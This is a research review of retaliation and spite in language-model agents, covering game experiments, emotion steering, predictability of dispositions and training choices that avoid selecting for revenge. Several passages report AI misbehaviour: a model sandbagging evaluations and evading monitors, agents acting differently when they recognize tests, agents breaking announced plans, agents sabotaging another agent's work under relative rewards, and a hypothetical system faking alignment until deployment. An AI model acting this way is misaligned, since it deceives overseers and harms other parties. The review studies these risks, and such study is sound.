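In a repeated game, a model stopped retaliating when retaliation could no longer bring a later gain. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play a version of the game between two sellers. An agent that brings x to market while its rival brings y earns x(15 − x − y). If each maximizes its own payoff, each brings 5 and earns 25. If they both hold back, each brings 3.75 and earns about 28. Both agents started at 5 and had dropped to 3.75 by the fifth round.

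In the sixth round, the researchers made one seller bring 5.625, and the other agent retaliated by raising its own amount to 5. Most of this increase was in the agent's own interest, according to Yao and colleagues' payoff formula. The table shows what both sides earn while the first seller brings 5.625.

| Agent brings | Agent earns | Betrayer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (continues to cooperate) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
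| 4.69 (maximizes its own payoff) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| 5 (what it did) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

Only the agent's increase in quantity from 4.69 to 5 was punishment at a loss, lowering its own payoff by about 0.1 and the betrayer's by about 1.8. When the researchers then had the betrayer cut its quantity to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

In another run, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the next-to-last round. In the last round, the other brought 5.25, the quantity that earns the most against 4.5. A vengeful agent would have brought more. Yao and colleagues report that the agents reasoned by backward induction and dropped the punishment because it had no future use.

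This is how a bluffer behaves, but the prompts encouraged it. The printed prompt for the sellers' game told the agents to maximize their total payoff, and a model that follows this instruction competently should not punish in the last round, whatever it has learned about human revenge. A prompt for a companion game told the agent to punish a rival that exploited it. The study therefore shows that a capable model can use retaliation as a tool, but not what the same model would do without a payoff to maximize.

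### Induced emotions

Several researchers have tested whether induced emotions change how models respond to unfairness. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in two ways. They prompted the model to simulate a feeling, and they steered it by adding a pattern associated with an emotion to its internal activity as it runs.

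Without an induced emotion, the model mostly chose whichever gamble had the higher expected payoff. Sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as they do in people. Anger made it assign harsher punishments when it judged descriptions of legal cases. Across the study, prompts produced large and often exaggerated changes. For example, a model prompted to feel mild fear never gambled. The effects of steering were smaller and less reliable, but they resembled human behavior more closely.

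Other experiments with small models gave mixed results. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that steering changed several models' responses to ultimatum offers in the same direction as in people, but the effects varied between models and were weak or reversed in a game about escalation. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy left a model's writing fluent, while steering toward anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. If a model steered toward anger punishes more, that may be partly because it has stopped working properly.

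Sofroniew and colleagues provide the best evidence that such patterns matter in a large commercial model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and used the model's internal activity to find a pattern for each emotion. Adding the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity made it less inclined to choose that activity. They also report that emotion patterns affect how often the model resorts to blackmail, which involves threats but not necessarily retaliation.

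Researchers did not find any lasting activity in the model that stored the assistant's own emotional state. The model can instead recompute the emotion from earlier parts of a conversation. A grudge in such a model would presumably depend on some record of the offense and should end when that record is gone.

Asking a model how it feels is an unreliable way to detect such a state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a strong anger pattern to a Qwen model and asked it to choose between "anger" and "fear". The pattern shifted the model's probabilities toward "anger" in 97 percent of trials, but the share of trials in which the model chose "anger" fell from 59 to 48 percent. This is another reason to be cautious about the emotion ratings in the study by Liu and colleagues.

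### Familiar games, imaginary money and role play

The ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recognize them and give the answer it associates with them. This could make the model seem more retaliatory than it is if that answer is that people reject low offers, or less retaliatory if the answer is that a rational player accepts them. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises this objection and adds that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Disguising the game as an ordinary task, such as negotiating over a late delivery, would help with both problems.

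Another weakness is that the money is imaginary. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) states that the tokens "have real monetary value", but a model playing the responder loses nothing by giving them up. The people in the study by Liu and colleagues also had little at stake, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan, but they still responded to the cost more than the models did. A better test would give an agent control of a real budget and a task that it could complete only with enough money left. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence only shows what models choose when a loss is described to them.

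Prompts can also assign a model a role, explicitly or implicitly. In an illustration by Tak and colleagues, the model reasons that it should avoid gambling because the user wants it to show fear. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompts described how sensitive to injustice the people played by the agents were. Agents without such descriptions behaved less like the human participants.

Small changes in wording can have large effects as well. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a revised prompt changed one of GPT-4o's choices in sequential prisoner's dilemmas from 95 percent to 2 percent. The choice was apparently whether to cooperate after the other player had defected. A disposition ought to be more stable than that. (The lower figure is not evidence of revenge at a loss, since defecting also paid more.)

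Role play weakens the case that a model has a vengeful disposition of its own, but the behavior can still do harm, because the assistant is also a character the model has learned to play. A company might instruct its negotiating agent to be tough, or a hostile message might make the conversation resemble a feud. If the model then responds as a tough or vengeful character would, it could turn down real deals that would have benefited its user.

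### What human feedback would reward

If tuning follows people's judgments, its effect on retaliation depends partly on whether people approve of an AI agent that rejects an unfair offer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 American adults how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer, from 0 to 10, in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus if a randomly selected answer matched the most common one in their group, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would find appropriate.

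Overall, raters did not judge rejection by a language model acting for a person to be significantly less appropriate than rejection by the person. On a scale from −1 to 1, they scored the model's rejections about 0.06 to 0.11 lower for offers of 0 to 3, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People may therefore still disapprove slightly of models that reject very low offers.

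Another group rated how appropriate it was for a person to reject a language model's offers. They rated this as more appropriate than rejecting the same offers from a human, but the difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more. People seem more accepting when someone turns down a generous offer from a model, but there is no sign that they think a model's unfair offers deserve more punishment than a human's.

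These results suggest that raters would not train a model to accept unfair offers simply because it is a machine. They are weaker evidence about harsher retaliation, since rejecting an offer is a mild response that many people consider fair. The participants also judged a hypothetical case in which they had nothing to lose. A user whose agent has just turned down 2 units might rate the rejection differently, especially if the user had asked only for the best available deal. Ratings from users who bear the loss could therefore weaken a model's readiness to reject unfair offers, although ratings from onlookers could preserve it.

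## What others can know about an AI agent's dispositions

A readiness to reject bad offers benefits an AI agent only if others know about it before they decide what to offer. In the ten-unit game, a rare rejecter does better than an accepter only if proposers recognize it in more than 40 percent of encounters, though about 7 percent can be enough once rejecters are common. Strangers' faces reveal too little for proposers to reach the 40 percent threshold. People who deal with an AI agent may know much more, because they can make thousands of trial offers to the same model. But they usually can't see the instructions its user gave it, which may leave them knowing much less.

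| Source of information | What it reveals | Who has access | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | The rules that the agent should follow | Anyone | The agent may break them or have other instructions too |
| Code or weights | A program's exact rule, or the numbers that determine a neural network's behavior | The developer, or anyone if they are public | Nobody can read a large network's weights like a program |
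| Trial runs | Responses to the situations tried | Anyone who can use the same model | The agent may respond differently to a test |
| Experience with copies | Responses to real offers | Anyone who has dealt with a copy or heard from someone who has | Copies may have different instructions |
| The agent's own statements | What it claims it would do | Anyone who can talk to it | It may be bluffing or wrong about itself |
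| Visible reasoning | What it considers before acting | Mainly the developer | The text may leave out what matters |
| Interpretability (the study of a network's internal activity) | Patterns that accompany a response or an emotion | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The pattern may mean something else |

### Published rules

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested nine strategies, each written as a short document in plain language. In each encounter, one side, the divider, could split 60 units equally or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both sides' documents and made the decision that the divider's document called for. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

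A strategy that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.06. A strategy that refuses to share with takers, or with anyone who shares with takers, came second with 59.01. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43.

A strategy could lose a lot if others misread its document. Because Glass scored the amounts on a logarithmic scale, missing out on a share of 30 units lowered a strategy's score about five times as much as taking 60 units instead of 30 would raise it. Misreadings seem to have been rare, however. When two other models read the same documents, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the first model on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

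The experiment shows that when rules are public, agents can gain by treating others according to how those others behave. It doesn't show that agents can gain by retaliating at a loss, because taking everything always earned the divider more at that moment. The model also applied each document as written, so published rules were binding. The farms in Chassang's model could likewise rely on each other's visible constitutions. Outside such experiments, an agent could publish a rule that it rejects low offers and then accept them.

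### Programs that read each other

If a program makes the decision, an opponent who has read its code knows what it will do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs that can read one another's code, where no player would gain by submitting a different program.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Suppose both players submit this program:

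> Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

This program is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, a single added comment in one copy would make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem by using programs that establish through mathematical logic whether the opponent will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution, a program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's simulated move. The fixed probability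 keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Reading code can also make a threat credible. A responder program that rejects 2 will do so whatever it loses, so a proposer who has read it offers 5. A program can also demand more than a fair share. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. In the full ultimatum game with whole-unit offers, a responder whose program rejects anything below 9 gets 9 from a proposer who only wants money. But if the proposer has also submitted a program, one that always offers 2, both get nothing.

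Language models can read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled all names. The test gives no evidence that models can predict retaliation, because the partner never defected, so a strategy that retaliates fiercely and one that never retaliates could both count as cooperative.

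Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games and revise them nine times. The programs could read each other's code, and the agents could see the opponent's previous program before revising their own. Agents told to deceive tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not score much higher than them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents that maximized their own payoff displaced both. Access to code evidently does not guarantee that cooperative agents prevail.

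### What agents say and what others can predict

Most AI agents are not short programs, so others may have to ask them what they would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared several ways of predicting how models behave, using twelve model versions from six developers and nine tests of behavior such as lying under pressure and abandoning correct answers when a user objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual behavior, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

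| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own statement, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Trial runs on newly written scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model's own prediction, from its past behavior | 0.19 |
| The model's own prediction, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Another model's prediction, from the same past behavior | 0.28 |
| Average behavior of other models | 0.53 |

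Models predicted their own behavior no better than they predicted that of "capable AI agents in general". They also estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. None of the tests concerned revenge, but if the same bias applies, a vengeful model might sincerely deny being vengeful, and its disposition would then not deter anyone who believed the denial.

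Averages over other models predict a model's behavior well only where models behave alike. In tests of whether agents violate policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97 percent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. If most models retaliate in similar ways, a proposer can expect retaliation without knowing which model it is dealing with. That expectation would help preserve a common disposition to retaliate, but a rare retaliator among accepters would not benefit from it.

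AI models may become easier to predict as they become more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the decisions of more capable models are more coherent with each other, so an observer needs less information about each setting to predict them.

Announcements are also unreliable, because an agent may already plan to break them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models make a private plan, announce an action and then act. Where deception was most common, the models had already planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others did not, so even a sincere threat might not influence its target.

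A contract can bind an agent to what it says it will do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language models negotiate obligations before a game, and either a program enforces those obligations or a judge interprets them. If a program enforced an agent's promise to reject low offers, the agent would get the benefit of commitment without needing a desire for revenge.

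### Trial runs, copies and the recognition of tests

A proposer can make a model many low offers and count the rejections instead of asking it what it would do. If the model's true rejection rate is 50%, 100 independent runs will usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points of that rate. When everyone makes fair offers, there is no record of how the model responds to low ones, but a tester can get this evidence by making low offers in trial runs with nothing at stake.

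But the trials have to resemble the real situation closely. The correlation of 0.14 for newly written scenarios shows that behavior in one situation may reveal little about behavior in another. In a test of whether agents act against the interests of the people they work for, trial runs did much better, with a correlation of 0.56.

Even a test that closely imitates a real encounter can be uninformative if the agent recognizes it as a test. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. They prove that, at least when players do not choose their programs at random, the possible outcomes are the same as if no one could read anyone else's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give testing as an example, since an agent that can tell tests from real encounters can act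 differently in the real ones without being detected. In the ten-unit game, a bluffer could reject every trial offer and accept the real one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This is evidence of what the model can do under pressure rather than of what it usually does. A model could also respond differently to a test without intending to deceive. People reject more low offers when they state their response in advance than when they face an actual offer, and a model might likewise reject more of them when it recognizes that no money is at stake.

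Real dealings with copies of an agent avoid this problem, but two copies may behave differently if they have different instructions or run in different software. Agents may also overestimate how much they have in common. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. When models compared another model's reasoning with their own, they consistently judged the two very similar. A cooperative agent that relied on such judgments could easily trust the wrong partner.

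### Visible reasoning and internal activity

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, agents had already planned in private to break most of the announcements they broke, so an observer who could read an agent's reasoning might foresee this. Usually only the developer can read that reasoning, and it may become less informative as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it evaded OpenAI's monitors.

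OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. But monitorability could continue to decline. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which run information through the same network layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all.

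Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity, so they do not depend on what the model writes. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained simple classifiers on this activity from before the models had written out their reasoning. The classifiers predicted the models' eventual answers to multiple-choice questions better than chance. But predicting a model's answer to a question it has already read is easier than predicting its response to a future provocation. If a pattern linked to anger appears only after a low offer, it comes too late to change that offer, as an angry face would. An inspector could provoke the pattern earlier with a trial offer, but the model might recognize the offer as a test.

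### When visibility favors revenge

Better visibility of an agent's disposition most clearly favors vengefulness in single encounters where proposers adjust their offers to the responder. When rejecters are rare, each 10-percentage-point increase in how often proposers recognize them raises the rejecters' average payoff by half a unit, while an accepter's payoff stays at 2.

Threats that depend on bluffing fail when others can see an agent's dispositions. Suppose the chain store has ten towns, rivals initially assign a 1/10 probability to its being strong, and *b* is one half. If rivals cannot tell which kind of chain they face, a weak chain keeps them out of the first seven towns. If they could see its payoffs, they would enter all ten, and it would give way every time, whereas a strong chain would keep them out of all ten. Visibility therefore increases the advantage of real commitment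 over bluffing. It leads to fewer threats if committed agents cannot arise, but if selection can produce them, visibility strengthens selection in their favor.

In games where both sides gain by cooperating, visibility also helps cooperative agents find each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs that had incomplete information about their opponents. A program cooperated if it judged that its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 50 percent, full cooperation became stable once signals about behavior removed 14 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When it was 80 percent, the signals had to remove 48 percent, and programs that required certainty needed complete information. Above these thresholds, every simulated population ended up cooperating. The thresholds depend on which programs are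 included and on an assumption about which proofs they can find.

Recognition of this kind, like the secret handshake, works against spite that agents regularly act on, but not against a threat that always succeeds. It also isn't always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

Visibility can also expose generous agents to punishment. When Glass simulated strong selection among the nine published strategies, about 80 percent of random starting populations ended up with no agents that always share, while a strategy that punishes such agents for sharing with takers survived. In the other 20 percent, generous agents survived alongside a strategy that refuses to share with anyone who would exploit them.

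All these effects depend on what the other player knows. A developer who reads an agent's private reasoning or internal activity may discover that it is vengeful, but the agent will not get better offers unless proposers find out too.

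## Training choices that avoid selecting for revenge and escalation

Developers choose the scores, tasks, examples and partners that shape an AI agent, so they can remove some of the conditions that give an advantage to agents that retaliate at a loss. In 2023, Macé and colleagues listed several ways to do this that they had not tested, and later experiments are relevant to some of them. Each change addresses a different source of retaliation and can leave other sources in place or create new problems.

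| Change | What it removes | What it can leave or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score agents on their own results | The gain in rank from harming a rival | The gain from being feared |
| Replace tasks in which toughness makes others yield | The gain from being feared | Revenge learned from human text |
| Reward benefit to others | Part of both gains | Agents that others exploit |
| Filter examples and ratings | Revenge copied from people | Revenge learned in competition |
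| Stage betrayals during training | Excessive punishment that training never tests | Agents that never punish |
| Vary the partners | Habits that suit only one kind of partner | Extortion |

### Scoring agents on their own results

If only rank counts, an agent can gain by harming a rival even when the harm changes nobody's behavior. Suppose four programs play the ten-unit game in a tournament. Before the last match, program A has 60 points, B has 55, and C and D have fewer than 50. In that match, B offers A 2 of the ten units.

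| A's response | A's total | B's total | A's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 62 | 63 | Second |
| Reject | 60 | 55 | First |

A should accept if the organizers pay for points, because A would lose 2 units by rejecting. But if they reward only the winner, A should reject, even though the tournament is over and there is nothing left to deter.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers paying entrants in proportion to their points the most principled system, but an impractical one. People would earn money just for entering, and an entry fee might bring the tournament under gambling regulations. He proposes instead splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, and the organizers rank it only against those in its own.

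Suppose A and C are in one group and B and D in the other. Rejecting B's offer still takes 8 units from B, but A now competes only with C for a place, so losing 2 units can only hurt A's chances. In the replicator equations for the ten-unit game, responders likewise compete only with other responders, and rejection never increases their share.

The split makes the results less informative, because in a field of 40 each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also rerun the published programs as a single tournament. If the new ranking brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to write spiteful programs. Organizers could publish only the places within each group, but then nobody could tell a narrow win from a clear one.

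A larger field reduces the benefit of harming a random opponent. But Oesterheld points out that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they recognize each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part. He guesses that this problem has been minor in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offered few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself.

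Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, compared relative and absolute rewards by describing them to language models, not by training on them. Two agents based on the same model each had to complete a software release before a deadline. A completed release scored 100. Each agent's instructions covered only its own release, but the software also let it cancel the other's work. With S₁ as an agent's own score and S₂ as the other's, its reward was either S₁ or

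50 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

An agent that was going to fail while the other succeeded would get 0 under either rule. Sabotage would raise its relative reward to 50 but leave its absolute reward at 0. The table shows how many of 52 episodes included sabotage when the agents' list of possible actions mentioned it.

| Model | Own result | Relative result | Own result, effect of sabotage stated | Relative result, effect of sabotage stated |
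|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

When the list did not state the effect of sabotage, the difference between the two rewards was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, committed no sabotage in 100 episodes. The other agent had done nothing wrong, so these results are evidence about escalation, not revenge. They don't show what training on a relative reward would do.

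### Replacing tasks that reward toughness

Absolute scoring still rewards being feared, because a responder known to reject low offers earns 5 of its own points instead of 2. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest removing tasks with strategic substitutes, where one player's tougher action leads the other to yield. In Chicken, for example, a driver has more reason to swerve when the other is more likely to keep going. They would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.

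The theory of evolving preferences and simulations support this, but nobody appears to have tested it in AI training. Removing most of these tasks may not be enough. In the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, a strongly harmful game had nearly its full effect once it made up a tenth of encounters. The change should matter most where developers select whole agents or use opponent shaping, because an ordinary policy gradient mostly leaves out the value of being feared.

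Some zero-sum tasks serve a safety purpose, such as "debate", in which two models argue opposite sides to help a judge find mistakes. Macé and colleagues do not want their proposal to interfere with such methods. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how competition affects discussions among models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

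When the models wrote persuasive essays, competition raised a score for hostile, boastful and similar conduct from 0.27 to 1.18 and lowered a score for factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26. Adding a judge who commented on the quality of the work after each round lowered the conduct score to 0.71 and raised the accuracy score to 0.36. But on difficult factual questions, adding the judge cut the share of correct answers from 20 to 10 percent. The prompt combined competition with a threat of removal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. By contrast, Yao and colleagues report that agents tend to maximize the players' total payoff over several rounds if the prompt indicates that the game is not zero-sum.

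### Rewarding benefit to others

A reward for helping others can offset the pressure toward spite. In the example of the two sellers who know each other's preferences, a moderately spiteful seller earns a profit of 0.120 against a selfish rival, while a selfish one earns 0.111. If developers instead score each seller on its own profit plus half of its rival's, the spiteful seller scores 0.165 and the selfish one 0.167. With this weight, no other preference scores better than selfishness against a selfish rival.

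Putting too much weight on a rival's profit makes a seller easy to exploit. If the rival's profit counts as much as the seller's own, the seller scores highest against a selfish rival by selling nothing, which leaves the rival a profit of 0.25.

Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in language models trained to maximize the sum of both players' rewards. Two such models playing Trust-and-Split together earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum, but greedy partners easily exploited them.

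Describing the ethical stakes in a prompt is not a reliable substitute for changing the reward. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put models in repeated games with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

### Filtering examples and ratings

Developers can also limit what a model copies from people. Macé and colleagues propose filtering the examples that models imitate and instructing the people who write them. If half of the examples involving a low offer show a rejection, a model trained on them learns to reject low offers half the time. Filtering out nine tenths of the rejections before training lowers that rate to about 9 percent.

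A filter has to distinguish revenge from reasonable refusal, or the model will learn to accept anything. *neuralFOMO* (2025) includes an exchange in which the model Qwen-3-30B first cooperated, then responded to an opponent's aggressive move by giving up four points to lower the opponent's score. A filter would have to catch this kind of response, though one selected exchange cannot show how common it is. Human demonstrations and ratings also need checking. Negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, so the examples and ratings they provide could favor toughness even if they don't want revenge.

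Developers can generate new training examples instead of filtering human ones. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on examples derived from payoff formulas. A fairly small set of examples substantially changed the model's behavior. One version became more selfish, while the other tended to cooperate when universal cooperation would give the best overall result. Both sometimes acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs. The results show that generated examples can change how a model treats others, but the experiment did not try to remove revenge.

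### Staging betrayals

Training can reduce excessive punishment only if something triggers that punishment during training. Suppose two agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. A betrayal gains 2 points over cooperating, so two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter it, because they leave the betrayer with 4 points fewer than two rounds of cooperation would.

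An agent that would punish a defection for two rounds and one that would punish it forever both earn 300 points if nobody ever defects. But if the training program makes their partner defect in round 50, punishing for two rounds lowers the punisher's total by 4 points, while punishing forever lowers it by 100. Staged defections can also reveal harshness in existing models. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 mostly defected after its partner had defected once.

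Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalizing spiteful responses. Developers could train an adversary to find these situations, but *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) warns that rewarding an agent for lowering another's payoff can lead to "self-sabotage", in which the agent acts against its own interests. The paper proposes training methods that keep agents rational. An adversary trained without them may learn to harm others even when this lowers its own payoff, so developers should not deploy it or train other agents to imitate it.

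Training on staged betrayals can also remove too much punishment. In the ten-unit game, staged low offers keep coming whatever the responder does, so each rejection loses the responder 2 units and deters nobody. A responder trained only on such offers would learn to accept them all. It also needs to train with proposers who take advantage of responders that accept low offers.

Suppose a tenth of offers are staged low offers and all other proposers know how often the responder rejects. A responder who rejects 40 percent of low offers does better than one who rejects all or none of them, just as when proposers make low offers by mistake. But an ordinary policy gradient would still not credit rejection for the better offers it leads to, so developers would have to compare whole policies or use some form of opponent shaping.

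### How much punishment is enough

Cooperation often depends on some punishment. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, defectors took over when punishments were too mild. In a bargaining game without messages, Piche and colleagues found that an agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 while its greedy partner earned 141.7. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to reciprocate, and earned 82.0 against a greedy partner that earned 86.5. When paired with each other, they earned about 110 each, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents.

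Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games. The training method also failed on the model Olmo 3 7B when Piche and colleagues used it without adjusting the settings. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

Tang and colleagues measured how much punishment was needed to produce cooperation in a public goods game. Each of five players could contribute 1 unit to a pool, which was then tripled and split equally among all five. A contributor got back 0.6 of its own unit, a loss of 0.4. Contributing therefore became the better choice if each of the other four players fined a non-contributor more than 0.1. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every tested cost to the punisher, up to 1.4. Fines of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

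Their rule also scaled punishment to the offense. Players who contributed 0.1 units got 79 percent of the full fine, and those who contributed 0.2 units got 70 percent. Identifying offenses correctly mattered more than ending punishment. When a randomly initialized network determined which actions deserved punishment, the agents' combined score in the Coin Game fell from 24.628 to 0.010. An unforgiving rule that identified offenses correctly hardly changed the score when agents using it played each other.

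Even successful deterrence can involve a lot of aggression. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a reciprocating agent led a selfish learner to cooperate without seeing the learner's rewards. But in a game about collecting apples and cleaning, the reciprocating agent was far more aggressive with the selfish learner than with a copy of itself, attempting about 60,000 "zaps" rather than 11,000. The cooperation rate alone would not show whether an agent is using more force than it needs.

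Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish in order to deter bad behavior, not out of a desire to harm the offender. In principle, developers might train an agent to follow a punishment policy that was worth adopting in advance, even when a particular punishment no longer helps. Such an agent would be a committed type without being vengeful. Macé and colleagues think this could be difficult in practice and say developers still need good tests to distinguish justified punishment from spite.

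### Varying the partners

An agent that always trains with the same partner may learn habits that fail with others. Piche and colleagues therefore had their agents sometimes play earlier versions of themselves. When they removed the earlier versions, average rewards in the bargaining game without messages fell from 111 to 83, about the level of greedy play, while results in the other two games changed little. Without the opponent-shaping term, however, all runs ended in greedy play even with the earlier versions included.

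In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, training with varied partners taught agents to adapt, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When two of these agents tried to extort each other, both moved toward cooperation. An agent that met only an adaptable partner learned to extort it. Developers who use varied partners should therefore include other learning agents that are also able to extort, and test the final agent with partners that give in easily.

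### Would a milder agent get worse deals?

If others can see that an agent has become less vengeful, they may offer it less. Macé and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals but expect the effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know what shapes the agent's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining that does not depend on those preferences.

They add that reducing spite is most likely to matter if developers fail to give an AI system the intended goals. In that case, the system getting the worse deals would not share human goals anyway. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

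The first reply weakens as agents become easier to inspect. When rejecters are common, an accepter loses an average of 0.3 units per encounter if proposers recognize it 10% of the time, but 2.7 units if they recognize it 90% of the time. Vengefulness has no commitment value if nobody can recognize it, but it would still be worth reducing, because an agent could acquire it through ranking, imitation or faulty generalization.

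The reply about failed alignment does not help a company whose well-behaved agent negotiates contracts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, suggests that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that gets them good deals to one that always puts the common good first. Macé and colleagues accept that developers will need evidence that reducing spite does not make their systems much less competitive.

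Calibrated punishment avoids much of this problem. A responder that rejects 40 percent of low offers is just above the 37.5 percent needed to deter greedy proposers, but a proposer that estimates this rate from 100 trial offers could easily be wrong by several percentage points. Rejecting half of low offers would leave a safer margin. If a tenth of offers are low by mistake, raising the rejection rate from 40 to 50 percent lowers the responder's average only from 4.62 to 4.60 units, which is still more than the 4.5 it would get by always rejecting low offers.

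### Whether early training lasts

Later training could undo any of these changes. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect agents to preserve these better than other aspects of their behavior. How developers could shape those preferences depends on path-dependence, which is how much the things a system learns along the way affect the result of training.

If training is highly path-dependent, a system first acquires rough motives that help it earn reward, such as a wish to harm defectors. These motives later combine into a stable goal. If the system then comes to understand its training, it may behave well until deployment only to protect that goal. Developers would have to prevent spiteful motives early. They would also have to predict which motives a task creates and what goal will result, and Macé and colleagues acknowledge that neither may be possible.

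If training has low path-dependence, its early stages have no special importance, and the result depends on what the training rewards and which solutions a neural network learns most readily. Relying less on contests that reward only the highest scorer could then make spite less likely, since a system that fully adopted the goal of winning them might want to harm its rivals. But this works only if networks do not readily learn to fake the intended goal, and if the goal they learn carries over to new situations.

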